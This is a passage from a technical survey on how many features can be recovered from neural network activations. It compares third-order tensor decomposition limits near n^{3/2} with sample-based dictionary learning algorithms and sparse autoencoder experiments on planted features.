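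These numbers are only scalings, not predictions. The lower bound requires $\Delta\le n^{1/4}D^{-200}$ for polynomials of degree $D$, which means $\Delta\le2^{-197}$ at $n=4096$ and $D=2$. The upper bound holds only for extremely large $n$, and evaluating its polynomial term by term takes more than polynomial time. Carpentier and Verzelen leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can cluster with this amount of data.

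The required $N$ also depends strongly on the separation. For 65,536 centres, raising $\Delta^2$ from 1 to 16 reduces $N$ by a factor of 4096, to about $2.7\times10^{11}$. Once $\Delta^2$ is well above $\sqrt n=64$, no tensor is needed, because observations from the same group are visibly closer together than those from different groups.

An observation in the mixture contains one centre, while an activation contains perhaps 40 features, so activations overlap partially and do not fall into groups. The mixture also has independent noise in every coordinate, much longer in total than the centre, whereas in the exact sparse model only the other active features obscure a feature. Treating 39 of them as noise gives a variance of about $39/4096$ per coordinate. Rescaled to variance 1, the remaining feature has a squared length of about 105, which is above $\sqrt n$. By this rough analogy, features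 with 40 active at a time lie near the edge of the range where it is enough to compare activations directly, as some dictionary learning algorithms do. The figure of $10^{15}$ samples would apply to a case closer to a weak feature under heavy unstructured noise.

The noise level has an equally large effect when Anandkumar and colleagues estimate a mixture model from third-order moments and a good starting vector. Around $r$ samples suffice if the noise vector is about as long as a component, but it takes about $r^2n$ if each coordinate of the noise is as large as the whole component. For $r=65{,}536$, the number of samples needed rises from about 65,536 to $1.8\times10^{13}$.

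### Symmetric coefficients and structured directions

Features with symmetric coefficients are missing from $K$ but appear at order 4. A coefficient that equals $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $p/2$ each has fourth cumulant $p-3p^2$, which is close to $p$ for rare features.

Carpentier and Verzelen also considered a mixture model with $r$ pairs of opposite centres, where each observation is equally likely to use either member of its pair. Odd-order moments then have expectation zero, so if the lowest usable order would otherwise be odd, it becomes the next even number. For 65,536 pairs, the order rises from 3 to 4, and the lower bound on the sample size rises by a factor of $\sqrt n=64$, to about $7\times10^{16}$.

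Two features with equal weights and opposite directions $a$ and $-a$ cancel at order 3 but add up to $2\kappa\,a^{\otimes4}$ at order 4. This tensor determines the line spanned by $a$ but does not distinguish two opposite features from one feature with a symmetric coefficient.

Regular pentagons with equal weights also cancel at order 3, and order 4 is not enough to recover their features. The sum of $\cos^4(\theta-\theta_j)$ over the five angles is $15/8$ for every $\theta$, so the order-4 tensor determines the plane the features lie in but not their directions within it. The directions first affect the tensor at order 5, where the sum contains the term $\tfrac5{16}\cos5(\theta-\theta_1)$.

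Structure sometimes, but not always, increases the number of samples needed. For $r=2n$, centres that form $n$ perpendicular pairs of opposites need about $r^4$ samples, compared with roughly $r^{7/2}$ for Gaussian centres. Carpentier and Verzelen conjecture that centres built from an error-correcting code are easier to cluster than Gaussian centres when $r$ is about $n^2$ or a higher power of $n$, even though they match the moments of pure noise up to a higher order than Gaussian centres effectively do. The code's first informative tensor has a few large entries that are easy to find, while the Gaussian one spreads the same total over all its entries.

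### Dependent features

Independence removed the mixed terms from $K$, and dependent features bring them back. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, each fires with the same probability, and their on-off coefficients have correlation $\rho$. Working out the third cumulants gives, for a vector with overlaps $u$ and $v$ on the two directions,

$$f=\kappa\big[u^3+v^3+3\rho\,uv(u+v)\big].$$

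With $\rho=1$ this is $\kappa(u+v)^3$, the tensor of a single feature along $a_1+a_2$. That is reasonable, since two features that always fire together are indistinguishable in the data from a single feature.

For smaller $\rho$, the expression still has exactly one decomposition into two rank-one terms, so a uniqueness theorem would apply, but the recovered directions are wrong. They are proportional to $(1,\beta)$ and $(\beta,1)$, where $\rho=\beta/(1-\beta+\beta^2)$. A correlation of 0.1 tilts each direction by about 5 degrees towards the other, and a correlation of 0.5 tilts it by 21 degrees. Methods that look for the peaks of $f$ do worse. At $\rho=0.1$ each peak is 8 degrees off, and above $\rho=0.2$ the two peaks merge into one halfway between the features. A pair such as "French text" and "Paris" could easily be that strongly correlated.

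With many features, the mixed terms also add up. Anandkumar and colleagues proved a recovery result for dependent features at order 4, for $r$ up to a constant multiple of $n$, but it requires the average of $s_i^2s_j^2$ to be below about $1/n$ times the firing probability for every pair of features. At $n=4096$, this limits both the correlation between any two squared coefficients and the firing probability itself to about 0.0002. The firing probability is limited because the theorem uses the plain fourth moment, in which even independent features leave mixed terms. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every pair is as correlated as the bound allows. In text, most pairs of features are probably close to independent and a few are strongly related, and no theorem cited here covers that case.

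### Unequal frequencies

Since the weight of an on-off feature is roughly its firing probability, unequal frequencies change which number one should compare with $n^{3/2}$. In both power iteration and the spectral algorithms, the interference that feature $i$ suffers depends on the squared weights of the others. The effective number of competing components is

$$r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\kappa_j^2}{\kappa_i^2},$$

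which equals $r-1$ when all weights are equal. Frequent features have few effective competitors, since rare ones barely interfere with them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fall off like $1/j$, so the tenth most frequent feature fires a tenth as often as the most frequent one. The sum is then about $1.6\,i^2$, whether the layer has a hundred thousand features or a billion. It reaches 262,144 at $i\approx400$, so only the 400 most frequent features would stand out in the original tensor. If an algorithm could find these, subtract them exactly and continue, only the rarer features would interfere with feature $i$, and their effective number is about $i$. The limit of $n^{3/2}$ would then determine how far down the frequency list the algorithm could get, and the total number of features would hardly matter.

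However, the subtraction has to be very accurate. Feature 10,000 has one ten-thousandth of the weight of feature 1, so a relative error of 1/10,000 in feature 1's term is as large as feature 10,000's entire term. Sampling error also limits how many features can be recovered. Feature $i$ fires with frequency proportional to $1/i$, so even with perfect subtraction, reaching ten times further down the list takes about ten times as many activations.

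Existing proofs do not cover this situation. Without a good initial guess, the number of starting vectors that Anandkumar and colleagues need has an exponent that also grows with the fourth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest weight. A ratio of 10 makes that exponent 10,000 times larger than equal weights do.

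## Dictionary learning algorithms that use the samples directly

The limit near $n^{3/2}$ applies to algorithms whose only input is a third-order tensor. With a trained network, we have the activations themselves, and averaging them into a tensor discards information. Dictionary learning is the problem of recovering the feature directions, called the dictionary, from the activations, using the fact that only a few features are active at a time.

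### One feature per activation

Suppose each activation contains exactly one feature and no noise. Every activation is then a multiple of a feature direction, so dividing it by its length gives the direction up to sign. Grouping activations that lie on the same line removes the duplicates. This works for any number of features, as long as no two are parallel. With $r$ equally frequent features, about $r\log r$ activations are enough to see every feature, which is about 160 million activations for ten million features.

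The third-moment tensor of the same data is a weighted sum of the terms $a_j^{\otimes3}$. For a million random directions in 4096 dimensions, the tensor determines the directions, but the known fast algorithms can recover only up to about 262,144. Ten million directions could not be recovered from the tensor even with unlimited computing time, because a third-order tensor of this size determines at most about 2.8 million. In this example, both limits come from the tensor rather than the data.

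Grouping samples still works with moderate noise. In the Gaussian mixtures that Carpentier and Verzelen study, comparing distances is enough if the centres are long compared with the noise. They prove that low-degree polynomials fail when the centres are shorter and outnumber the dimensions, unless there are more than $r^2$ observations, where $r$ is the number of centres. For 65,536 centres, $r^2$ is 4.3 billion.

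### Comparing activations that contain several features

Let $s$, without an index, be the number of features active in one activation. Take two activations $u$ and $v$ whose active features have strength 1 and random signs. If they share a feature, it contributes $+1$ or $-1$ to the inner product $u\cdot v$. The other terms are overlaps between different directions. Each is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and their sum is about $s/\sqrt n$ in size.

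With $s=8$ and $n=4096$, this background is about 0.125. Suppose we link two activations whenever their inner product exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. A pair that shares no feature is linked with a probability of about two in a million. With 262,144 features, one pair in 4096 shares a feature, and nearly all of these pairs are linked. Adding features makes such pairs rarer but does not change the background, so the cut-off only has to rise slightly as $r$ grows. With $s=40$, the background is 0.63 and the links become unreliable.

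A link does not reveal which feature the two activations share. An activation may share one feature with a second activation and a different one with a third. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, solve this by counting common links:

1. Link every two activations whose inner product exceeds $\tfrac12$ in absolute value.
2. Pick a linked pair at random, and collect every activation that has many common links with both members of the pair. If the pair shares exactly one feature, the collection consists of all activations that contain this feature.
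3. Discard a collection if a smaller one contains the same pair. This removes the collections that come from pairs sharing several features.
4. In each remaining collection, use the signs of the inner products to find the sign of the shared feature in each activation. Flip the activations accordingly and average them. The other features cancel because their signs are random.

Step 2 works because three activations with a common feature have many more common links than three in which each pair shares a feature but no feature is common to all. For $r=262{,}144$ and $s=8$, at least 15 in a million activations link to all three in the first case, and at most about 0.07 in a million do in the second.

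The theorem assumes that any two directions have an overlap of at most $\mu/\sqrt n$, a property called incoherence. The nonzero coefficients must have mean zero and magnitudes between 1 and a constant, and they must be independent once we know which features are active. Any three features may be active together more often than chance predicts, but only by a constant factor. The number of active features must satisfy

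$$s\le c\,\min\Big(\frac{\sqrt n}{\mu\log n},\;r^{2/5}\Big)$$

for a constant $c$. Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers the directions to any accuracy in polynomial time, from about $(r^2/s^2+rs^2)\log r$ activations.

The theorem puts no upper limit on $r$. Random directions remain incoherent even for $r=n^{100}$, so the proof covers far more than $n^{3/2}$ or even $n^2$ features. A version with conditions on larger groups of features replaces $r^{2/5}$ with any power of $r$ below $r^{1/2}$.

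For 262,144 features with 8 active, the formula gives about $1.3\times10^{10}$ activations, and comparing all pairs takes around $7\times10^{23}$ steps. For $n^2$ (16.8 million) features, it gives $7\times10^{13}$ activations. The sparsity condition is very strict at this width. The largest overlap among 262,144 random directions is about $6.6/64$, so $\mu\approx6.6$, and with $c=1$ the condition allows only $s\approx1.2$. The estimate with $s=8$ is more optimistic because it uses typical overlaps, whereas the theorem uses the largest.

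*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) gives an algorithm that needs far fewer activations, slightly more than $r\log r$. The algorithm links activations in the same way, picks a linked pair, and takes all activations linked to both. If the pair shares a single feature, nearly all of these activations contain it and link to one another. If the pair shares several features, at least one in 16 pairs of these activations is not linked, so counting the unlinked pairs shows whether the original pair shares a single feature. If it does, the top singular vector of the group is close to that feature's direction.

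Their theorem also places no limit on $r$ in terms of $n$, but it requires $s$ to be at most of order $n^{1/4}$, which is 8 at $n=4096$, and of order $r^{1/4}$ for the error to vanish as the dimensions grow. Its explicit error bound is useful only when $n$ exceeds about $16{,}384\,s$, so it gives no guarantee for a layer of 4096 neurons. If all nonzero coefficients are $\pm1$ and $s$ is at most of order $n^{1/5}$ and $r^{1/6}$, a second stage recovers the directions exactly. It uses the approximate directions to estimate the coefficients, rounds these to signs, and solves a linear system for the directions.

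### Strengths, signs and dependence

Both theorems need active features to have comparable strengths. A feature with strength 0.1 in two activations contributes only 0.01 to their inner product, well below the background.

Both also assume that coefficients have random signs, whereas a feature such as "written in French" has a coefficient that is never negative. A standard remedy is to subtract one activation from another. The differences have symmetric coefficients but about twice as many active features, so 40 active features become about 80.

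When features occur together, subtraction does not make their signs independent. Suppose "French" and "Paris" each fire on 1% of inputs with a correlation of 0.1. They occur together 11 times as often as they would by chance, and in a difference they tend to have the same sign. The average in step 4 therefore contains the French direction plus about a tenth of the Paris direction, which tilts it by about 6 degrees. The third cumulant tensor gives nearly the same error. Using the samples directly avoids the limit on $r$ but not the error from dependent features.

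### Reweighting by a pair of activations

A single activation is a poor starting point for power iteration because it overlaps about equally with several active features. A second activation that shares just one of those features with the first singles out that feature.

Take such a pair $u$ and $v$ and average over fresh activations $x$:

$$M_{uv}=\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u)(x\cdot v)\,xx^\top\big].$$

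This is the covariance matrix with each activation weighted by its similarity to both $u$ and $v$. An activation that contains the shared feature has large inner products with both, and their signs consistently agree, so it adds to the matrix in the shared direction. For activations that resemble only one of the two, positive and negative weights cancel.

Consider four perpendicular features, each independently active with probability $q$ and then equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Let $u=a_1+a_2$ and $v=a_1+a_3$, so the shared feature is $a_1$. In the coordinates of the four features,

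$$M_{uv}=\begin{pmatrix}q&q^2&q^2&0\\q^2&q^2&q^2&0\\q^2&q^2&q^2&0\\0&0&0&q^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $q=0.01$ the top left entry is 100 times larger than any other, and the top eigenvector is within one degree of $a_1$.

The matrix $M_{uv}$ is the fourth-moment tensor with two of its indices multiplied by $u$ and $v$ and summed. Subtracting the products of covariances gives the same contraction of the fourth cumulant tensor:

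$$\sum_{j=1}^r\kappa_j\,(a_j\cdot u)(a_j\cdot v)\;a_ja_j^\top .$$

When the $\kappa_j$ are equal, the shared feature has a weight of about 1, a feature active in only one of the two activations has about $\sqrt{s/n}$, and a feature active in neither has about $s/n$. For $s=8$ and $n=4096$, these weights are about 1, 0.044 and 0.002. The pair of activations therefore provides a contraction that isolates one component, which the algorithms for fourth-order tensors have to search for.

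The many small terms limit $r$. For random directions, they add up to a matrix of norm about $rs/n^2$, mostly in the plane of $u$ and $v$, because features partly aligned with both have larger weights. By this rough estimate, the method works up to $r\approx n^2/s$, which is 2.1 million features for $s=8$ and about 420,000 for $s=40$. Both exceed $n^{3/2}$, as one would expect from fourth-order information. If we don't subtract the covariance terms from $M_{uv}$, they have relative size $s^2r/n^2$, so for $r$ close to $n$ they are small only if $s$ is well below $\sqrt n$.

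The proved range is narrower. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) analyses the uncorrected matrix for $r$ up to a constant multiple of $n$. The algorithm keeps the top singular vector of $M_{uv}$ if the largest singular value is at least of order $s/r$ and the next one is much smaller, which indicates exactly one shared feature. It can run until no new directions appear, so $r$ need not be known in advance. It requires incoherent directions and at most about $\sqrt n/(\mu\log^3n)$ active features. Its errors are below a small constant divided by $\log n$. Up to logarithmic factors, it uses about $rs$ activations and $rn^2N$ steps. For $r=8192$ and $s=8$, that is 65,536 activations and $9\times10^{15}$ steps, which a computing cluster can handle.

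Starting from these estimates, each round of alternating updates uses the current directions to estimate the coefficients, then moves the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. The error in the directions shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is about $\sqrt{s/n}$, and a modified update reduces it below every power of $1/n$. Arora and colleagues remark that $r$ can be larger if activations are sparser, but do not give a theorem for that case.

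### More than $\sqrt n$ active features

When $s$ reaches $\sqrt n$, which is 64 at $n=4096$, the inner product of two unrelated activations is about as large as the contribution of a shared feature. Three results allow larger $s$.

*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) weights the covariance by a single activation $u$, using $\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot u)^2xx^\top]$. This gives the features active in $u$ slightly more weight than the rest. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the ordinary covariance, and the top $s$ eigenvectors of the result span approximately the same space as the $s$ active features. Intersecting the subspaces from a few activations that share a feature gives that feature's direction, and two subspaces are enough when $r=262{,}144$ and $s=40$. The algorithm then finds which activations contain each feature and with which sign,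 and averages those activations after correcting for sign. The final error tends to zero as the number of activations grows.

Like random directions, the directions must spread evenly over the space and have small overlaps, and any $2s$ of them must be nearly perpendicular. The proof works for $s$ up to about $n/\log^6n$ with $r$ slightly above $n\log^2n$, and it needs about $n^4$ activations. It does not extend to $n^{3/2}$ features, because it requires $r\le c\,n^{3/2}/\sqrt s$ and its probability bound is meaningful only if $s^2$ is larger than $r$. Together these conditions keep $r$ below about $n^{6/5}$. The error also includes the term $rs/n^2$, multiplied by $\log^4n$, which agrees with the rough estimate for pairs of activations. The theorem gives no guarantee at $n=4096$, since $n/\log^6n$ is less than 1 until $n$ exceeds about 24 million.

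Higher moments offer another way to handle dense activations, because raising the order makes rare, strong contributions stand out. Suppose $s=40$ of $r=262{,}144$ features are active in 4096 dimensions. In the projection of an activation onto a feature direction $a_j$, the other features contribute a background with standard deviation 0.1, and the feature itself adds 1 with probability $s/r$. The feature then contributes $1.5\times10^{-4}$ to the fourth moment of the projection, while the background contributes $2.9\times10^{-4}$. In the sixth moment the feature's contribution is the same, but the background's falls to $1.4\times10^{-5}$.

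Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, turn this into a theorem. They form a moment tensor of high constant order $k$ and decompose it with sum-of-squares programs, which tolerate the large error that remains. The directions need not be incoherent. The matrix $\sum_ja_ja_j^\top$ must have norm at most a constant $\sigma$, and since $\sigma$ is at least $r/n$, this limits $r$ to $\sigma n$. The coefficients, scaled so that the average of $s_j^k$ is 1, must satisfy

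$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_i^{k/2}s_j^{k/2}\big]\le\tau\quad\text{for } i\ne j,$$

and any average that contains an odd power of some coefficient must be zero. For independent features, $\tau$ can be the probability that a feature is active. Features may also be dependent, as long as no two nearly always fire together.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if $\tau\le n^{-\delta}$ for some constant $\delta>0$, which allows about $n^{1-\delta}$ active features. If $\tau$ is a small constant, so that a constant fraction of the features is active, it takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. Ma and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time. In both results the accuracy is a fixed constant, and improving it requires a higher-order tensor.

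Neither result reaches $n^{3/2}$ features. In the theorem of Ma and colleagues, the order $k$ grows like $\log\sigma$ and the number of activations grows like $n^{O(k)}$. When $r=n^{3/2}$, $\sigma$ is at least $\sqrt n$, so $k$ would grow like $\log n$ and the running time would no longer be polynomial. Even constant orders are impractical, since $n^8$ is about $8\times10^{28}$ for $n=4096$.

### Random starting directions

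The standard practical methods start from a rough guess and alternate between estimating coefficients and directions. Their convergence proofs require the initial guess to be close to the truth. Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Atom Refinement* that a simpler procedure converges from a random start. Given a direction $d$, it selects the $N/r$ activations with the largest inner products $d\cdot x$, averages them, rescales the average to length 1, and repeats with the result as the new $d$.

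This resembles tensor power iteration, which averages all the activations with weights proportional to $(d\cdot x)^2$, except that the new procedure gives weight 1 to the top activations and 0 to the others. This cut-off is not a polynomial of fixed degree, so the iteration does not depend on a moment tensor of any particular order.

The proof tracks the fraction of selected activations that contain each feature. Suppose $d$ overlaps more with feature 1 than with feature 2. If a selected activation contains feature 2 but not feature 1, replacing feature 2 with feature 1 increases the inner product with $d$, so the new activation is also selected. At least as many selected activations therefore contain feature 1 as feature 2, and the ranking of the features never changes. Christie and colleagues show that a random start usually gives the leading feature enough of an advantage to dominate after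 three updates. Repeating from $r(\log r+t)$ random starts finds every feature with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. For 4096 features and 99% confidence, that is about 53,000 starts.

The theorem assumes perpendicular directions, so $r$ is at most $n$. It also assumes coefficients of 0 or 1 and a data set that contains every combination of $s$ features exactly once. For $r=4096$, such a data set has 11 billion activations when $s=3$ and about $2\times10^{24}$ when $s=8$. In numerical experiments, the procedure converges just as fast with partial data and with directions that are not perpendicular, but the proof does not cover those cases.

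### Proved ranges and the gap between them

| Result | Active features $s$ | Features $r$ | Activations $N$, up to logarithms | Past $n^{3/2}$? | Past $n^2$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | up to about $\sqrt n$ and $r^{2/5}$ | no upper limit | $r^2/s^2+rs^2$ | yes | yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | up to about $n^{1/4}$ and $r^{1/4}$ | no upper limit | $r$ | yes | yes |
| Arora and colleagues | up to about $\sqrt n$ | constant times $n$ | $rs$ | no | no |
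| Novikov and White | from about $\sqrt r$ to nearly $n$ | below about $n^{6/5}$ | $n^4$ when $s$ is nearly $n$ | no | no |
| Barak and colleagues | $n^{1-\delta}$ in polynomial time | constant times $n$ | a large power of $n$ | no | no |
| Ma and colleagues | small constant times $n$ | constant times $n$ | a large power of $n$ | no | no |
| Christie and colleagues | $s$ in every activation | at most $n$ | every combination of $s$ features | no | no |

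When activations are very sparse, polynomial-time algorithms can therefore recover more features than any third-order tensor determines. For denser activations, the proofs cover little more than $n$ features. None of these theorems covers $n^{3/2}$ features with $\sqrt n$ or more active at once.

The known hardness results near this gap concern particular methods or simpler models. Barak and colleagues report that Spielman, Wang and Wright, who gave an early algorithm for $r=n$, also proved that all similar algorithms fail once about $\sqrt n\log n$ features can be active. Other algorithms handle nearly $n$ active features, so this limit does not apply to all methods.

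The lower bound of Carpentier and Verzelen is broader, but it applies to activations with a single feature plus Gaussian noise. If the other active features are treated as such noise, the limit of direct comparison is about $\sqrt n$ active features. With 200 active features and $r=65{,}536$, the squared length of one feature is about 21 times the noise variance per coordinate. By the theorem's scaling, ignoring constants, low-degree polynomials would then need about $1.3\times10^{11}$ activations. The analogy may be too pessimistic, because the other features have structure that Gaussian noise lacks. When the feature directions are known, the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues allows on the order of $n/\log r$ active features, about 330 for 262,144 features.

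A layer with $n=4096$, 262,144 features and 40 active at a time is a borderline case. Unrelated activations have inner products of about 0.63, too large to separate them reliably from related ones. In the matrix weighted by a pair of activations, the interference is also about 0.63 of the signal, even after subtracting the covariance terms. The sixth moment separates features from background by a factor of about 10. A sixth-order method would need each feature to fire roughly $40^3=64{,}000$ times, or about 420 million activations in total. That much data is easy to collect, but no theorem in the table provides a fast way to search its sixth moments for 262,144 peaks.

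## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

No theorem covers a layer with $n=4096$ and 262,144 features, 40 of them active at a time. Experimenters can study such cases by choosing the feature directions, generating a tensor or activations from them, and counting how many directions an algorithm finds. Nearly all of these experiments use a much smaller $n$.

### Tensor algorithms

The gap between theory and practice is widest for alternating least squares. At $n=100$, the convergence proofs for this method and its orthogonalized variant cover about three random components, even with the unknown constants set to 1. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* reports that, in practice, alternating least squares almost always decomposes a random order-3 tensor with $n=100$ and $r=n^{3/2}=1000$ correctly within 10 iterations of a random start. The book does not explain why, and a result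 at a single size cannot show at what rank the method fails or how that rank grows with $n$.

Anandkumar and colleagues tested power iteration on random tensors with $n=1000$ and up to $r=2000$ components, which is 6% of $n^{3/2}$. The average squared error of the recovered components was about 0.00001 for 10 components, 0.001 for 1000 and 0.002 for 2000. These values are almost exactly $r/n^2$, the square of the predicted error $\sqrt r/n$. Recovery became harder as $r$ grew, but much less so than suggested by their theory for random starts, which they call highly pessimistic. The experiment doesn't show where recovery fails, because each run used only 2000 starts. Even if every start led to a random component, 2000 starts would find only about 63% of 2000 components.

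The clearest failure point is for tensors of order 4. For each combination of $n$ and $r$, Wu and Zhou ran 1000 independent trials of power iteration, each with a random start and 1000 updates. The success rate dropped sharply near $r=n^2$, the order-4 counterpart of $n^{3/2}$. This boundary may not carry over to order 3, because the two forms have different averages over the sphere. The fourth-order form averages $3r/n^2$, which exceeds the value 1 at a component once $r$ passes $n^2/3$, while the third-order form averages zero.

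Unequal weights make components harder to recover even when $r$ is below $n$. The tests in *Orthogonalized ALS* used 30 random components in 100 dimensions and counted a component as found if its correlation with an output was at least 0.9. Standard alternating least squares (ALS) and power iteration did poorly when the weights were skewed, while orthogonalized ALS found every component of the exact tensor. With 5% noise in each entry and highly skewed weights, orthogonalized ALS also missed components, because the noise obscured the smallest ones.

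Ding and colleagues report no experiments with their spectral algorithm, which provably works up to about $n^{3/2}$ components. At $n=64$, its running time formula gives about $8\times10^{10}$ operations, ignoring constants, so an ordinary computer could probably run the algorithm.

### Sparse autoencoders with planted features

A sparse autoencoder's latents are the coefficients it computes for each activation. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested autoencoders on data with planted features. They scored each planted feature by its largest cosine similarity with any learned direction. Early tests typically used dictionaries only about twice as large as the dimension, which makes recovery easier.

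Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary 32 times as large as the dimension. They planted 3200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3200 latents and the correct sparsity. They compared four designs:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for every activation.
- BatchTopK keeps 20 per activation on average over a batch.
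- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

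In 100 dimensions, $n^{3/2}$ is 1000, and a generic symmetric third-order tensor determines at most 1716 components. No method that uses only the exact third cumulant tensor could therefore find 3200 generic directions, even with unlimited computing time. TopK, an ordinary autoencoder trained on samples, found nearly all of them, so the other three designs did not fail for lack of information in the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the hard limit on active latents left TopK less room to find alternative solutions.

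Recovering the coefficients would be difficult here even with the correct dictionary. The projection of an activation onto an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, while an active feature contributes about 1. By a rough estimate, if an encoder had every correct direction and kept the 20 largest projections, only about 7 of them would belong to active features. The directions were therefore easier to recover than the coefficients, which is consistent with the theory.

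In a more realistic setting, the firing probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reflect the difference in recovery.

At these frequencies, only about a tenth of the features have fewer than 1000 effective competitors, counting competing components by their squared weights. A third-order method would probably find about that share of the features unless it subtracted the frequent ones accurately. TopK found about four times as many.

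### Correlated and hierarchical features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active. Firing probabilities follow a power law, falling from 0.4 to 0.0005. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The features also have weak random correlations.

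Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4096 latents, reasoning that language models have more features than any dictionary trained on them. They scored each latent by how well its firing predicts that of the nearest true feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The best design, Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain information that a linear readout can use, but the autoencoders did not learn to extract all of it.

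The Matryoshka design recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on recovery. It picks latents one at a time, choosing the direction that best matches what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

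A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we fit an arbitrary vector by picking 25 directions, one at a time, from 4096 random directions unrelated to the data. In 1536 dimensions, the best direction at each step removes about 1% of the remaining squared length, so 25 steps remove about 20% of the total. In 256 dimensions, each step removes between 5% and 6%, and 25 steps remove about three quarters. A dictionary that has learned nothing therefore reconstructs better as $n$ shrinks, if its encoder searches well.

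The ranking of designs depends on the test. Matryoshka led on this benchmark, but it recovered fewer than a tenth of the features in the heavy-tailed test of Korznikov and colleagues. TopK did best in that test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. Shi and colleagues report no difference between Matryoshka and other designs in language models trained on board games, where researchers also know some of the true features. They also describe an analysis in which the optimal autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

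### Random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, by keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. One baseline froze the feature directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at or above 0.8.

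On each measure, at least one baseline came close to the fully trained autoencoder. The best baseline scores were 0.87 on automated ratings of interpretability (0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder), 0.69 on predicting concepts from single latents (0.72), and 0.73 on targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.72). No single baseline reached all of these scores. The baseline with frozen directions did best on concept prediction but scored only 0.55 on editing, while the third baseline did best on editing but scored 0.66 on concept prediction. The third baseline explained 79% of the variance, against 85% after full training. In 2304 dimensions, the chance that any of its 73,728 directions could reach a given feature direction is less than $10^{-315}$.

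Trained autoencoders still learn something, since full training explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on concept prediction and on editing. But the measures barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a nearly random one, so good scores are weak evidence of recovery. TopK's advantage on planted features also disappeared on real activations, where its random baselines remained competitive.

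### Existing tests and the $n^{3/2}$ line

| Test | $n$ | $r$ | $n^{3/2}$ | Most components a generic order-3 tensor determines | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3200 | 1000 | 1716 | 3200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, standard | 768 | 16,384 | 21,283 | 98,688 | 4096 |
| The same, fewest dimensions | 256 | 16,384 | 4096 | 11,050 | 4096 |
| The same, most dimensions | 1536 | 16,384 | 60,199 | 393,984 | 4096 |

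Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweep over $n$ crosses the line near $n=645$, but it can't be used to detect a threshold in $r$. The dictionary has at most a quarter as many latents as there are features throughout the sweep, and no tensor method was run on the same data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the benchmark with as many latents as features, but only at $n=768$, which is below the line. Its sweep over $n$ uses 4096 latents instead.

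The benchmark's designers estimate that 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Overlap grows only with the square root of $\log r$, so two cases with similar overlap can have very different ratios of $r$ to $n^{3/2}$. This ratio is 0.77 for the benchmark and would be about 9000 for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B's 2304 dimensions.

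No published experiment appears to run tensor methods and sample-based methods on the same planted features while $r$ crosses $n^{3/2}$. One could do it as follows:

1. Fix $n$, draw $r$ random unit directions, and generate activations with a few equally frequent active features. Raise $r$ in small steps from $n$ to beyond $n^2$.
2. Run alternating least squares, power iteration and the spectral algorithm on the exact third cumulant tensor, and then on the tensor estimated from the activations. If a method succeeds only on the exact tensor, sampling error is what limits it.
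3. Train a TopK autoencoder with $r$ latents on the same activations, and run a clustering algorithm that compares activations directly.
4. Match outputs to true directions one to one, and count those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Score a random dictionary too, because in 64 dimensions the best of 4096 random directions already has a similarity of about 0.4 with any given feature.

It would also help to start each tensor method at the true feature directions. If a method stays there but never reaches them from a random start, the search is failing, and the tensor still contains the information needed to recover them.

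This requires modest computing resources at $n=64$, where the tensor has 262,144 entries and a hundred million activations take up 26 gigabytes in single precision. Training still has to run long enough. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a first sweep on networks with 20 neurons and 20 features, where each feature could have had its own dimension, seemed to show 82% of the features sharing dimensions at the highest sparsity. The cause was insufficient training.

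### What small dimensions can show

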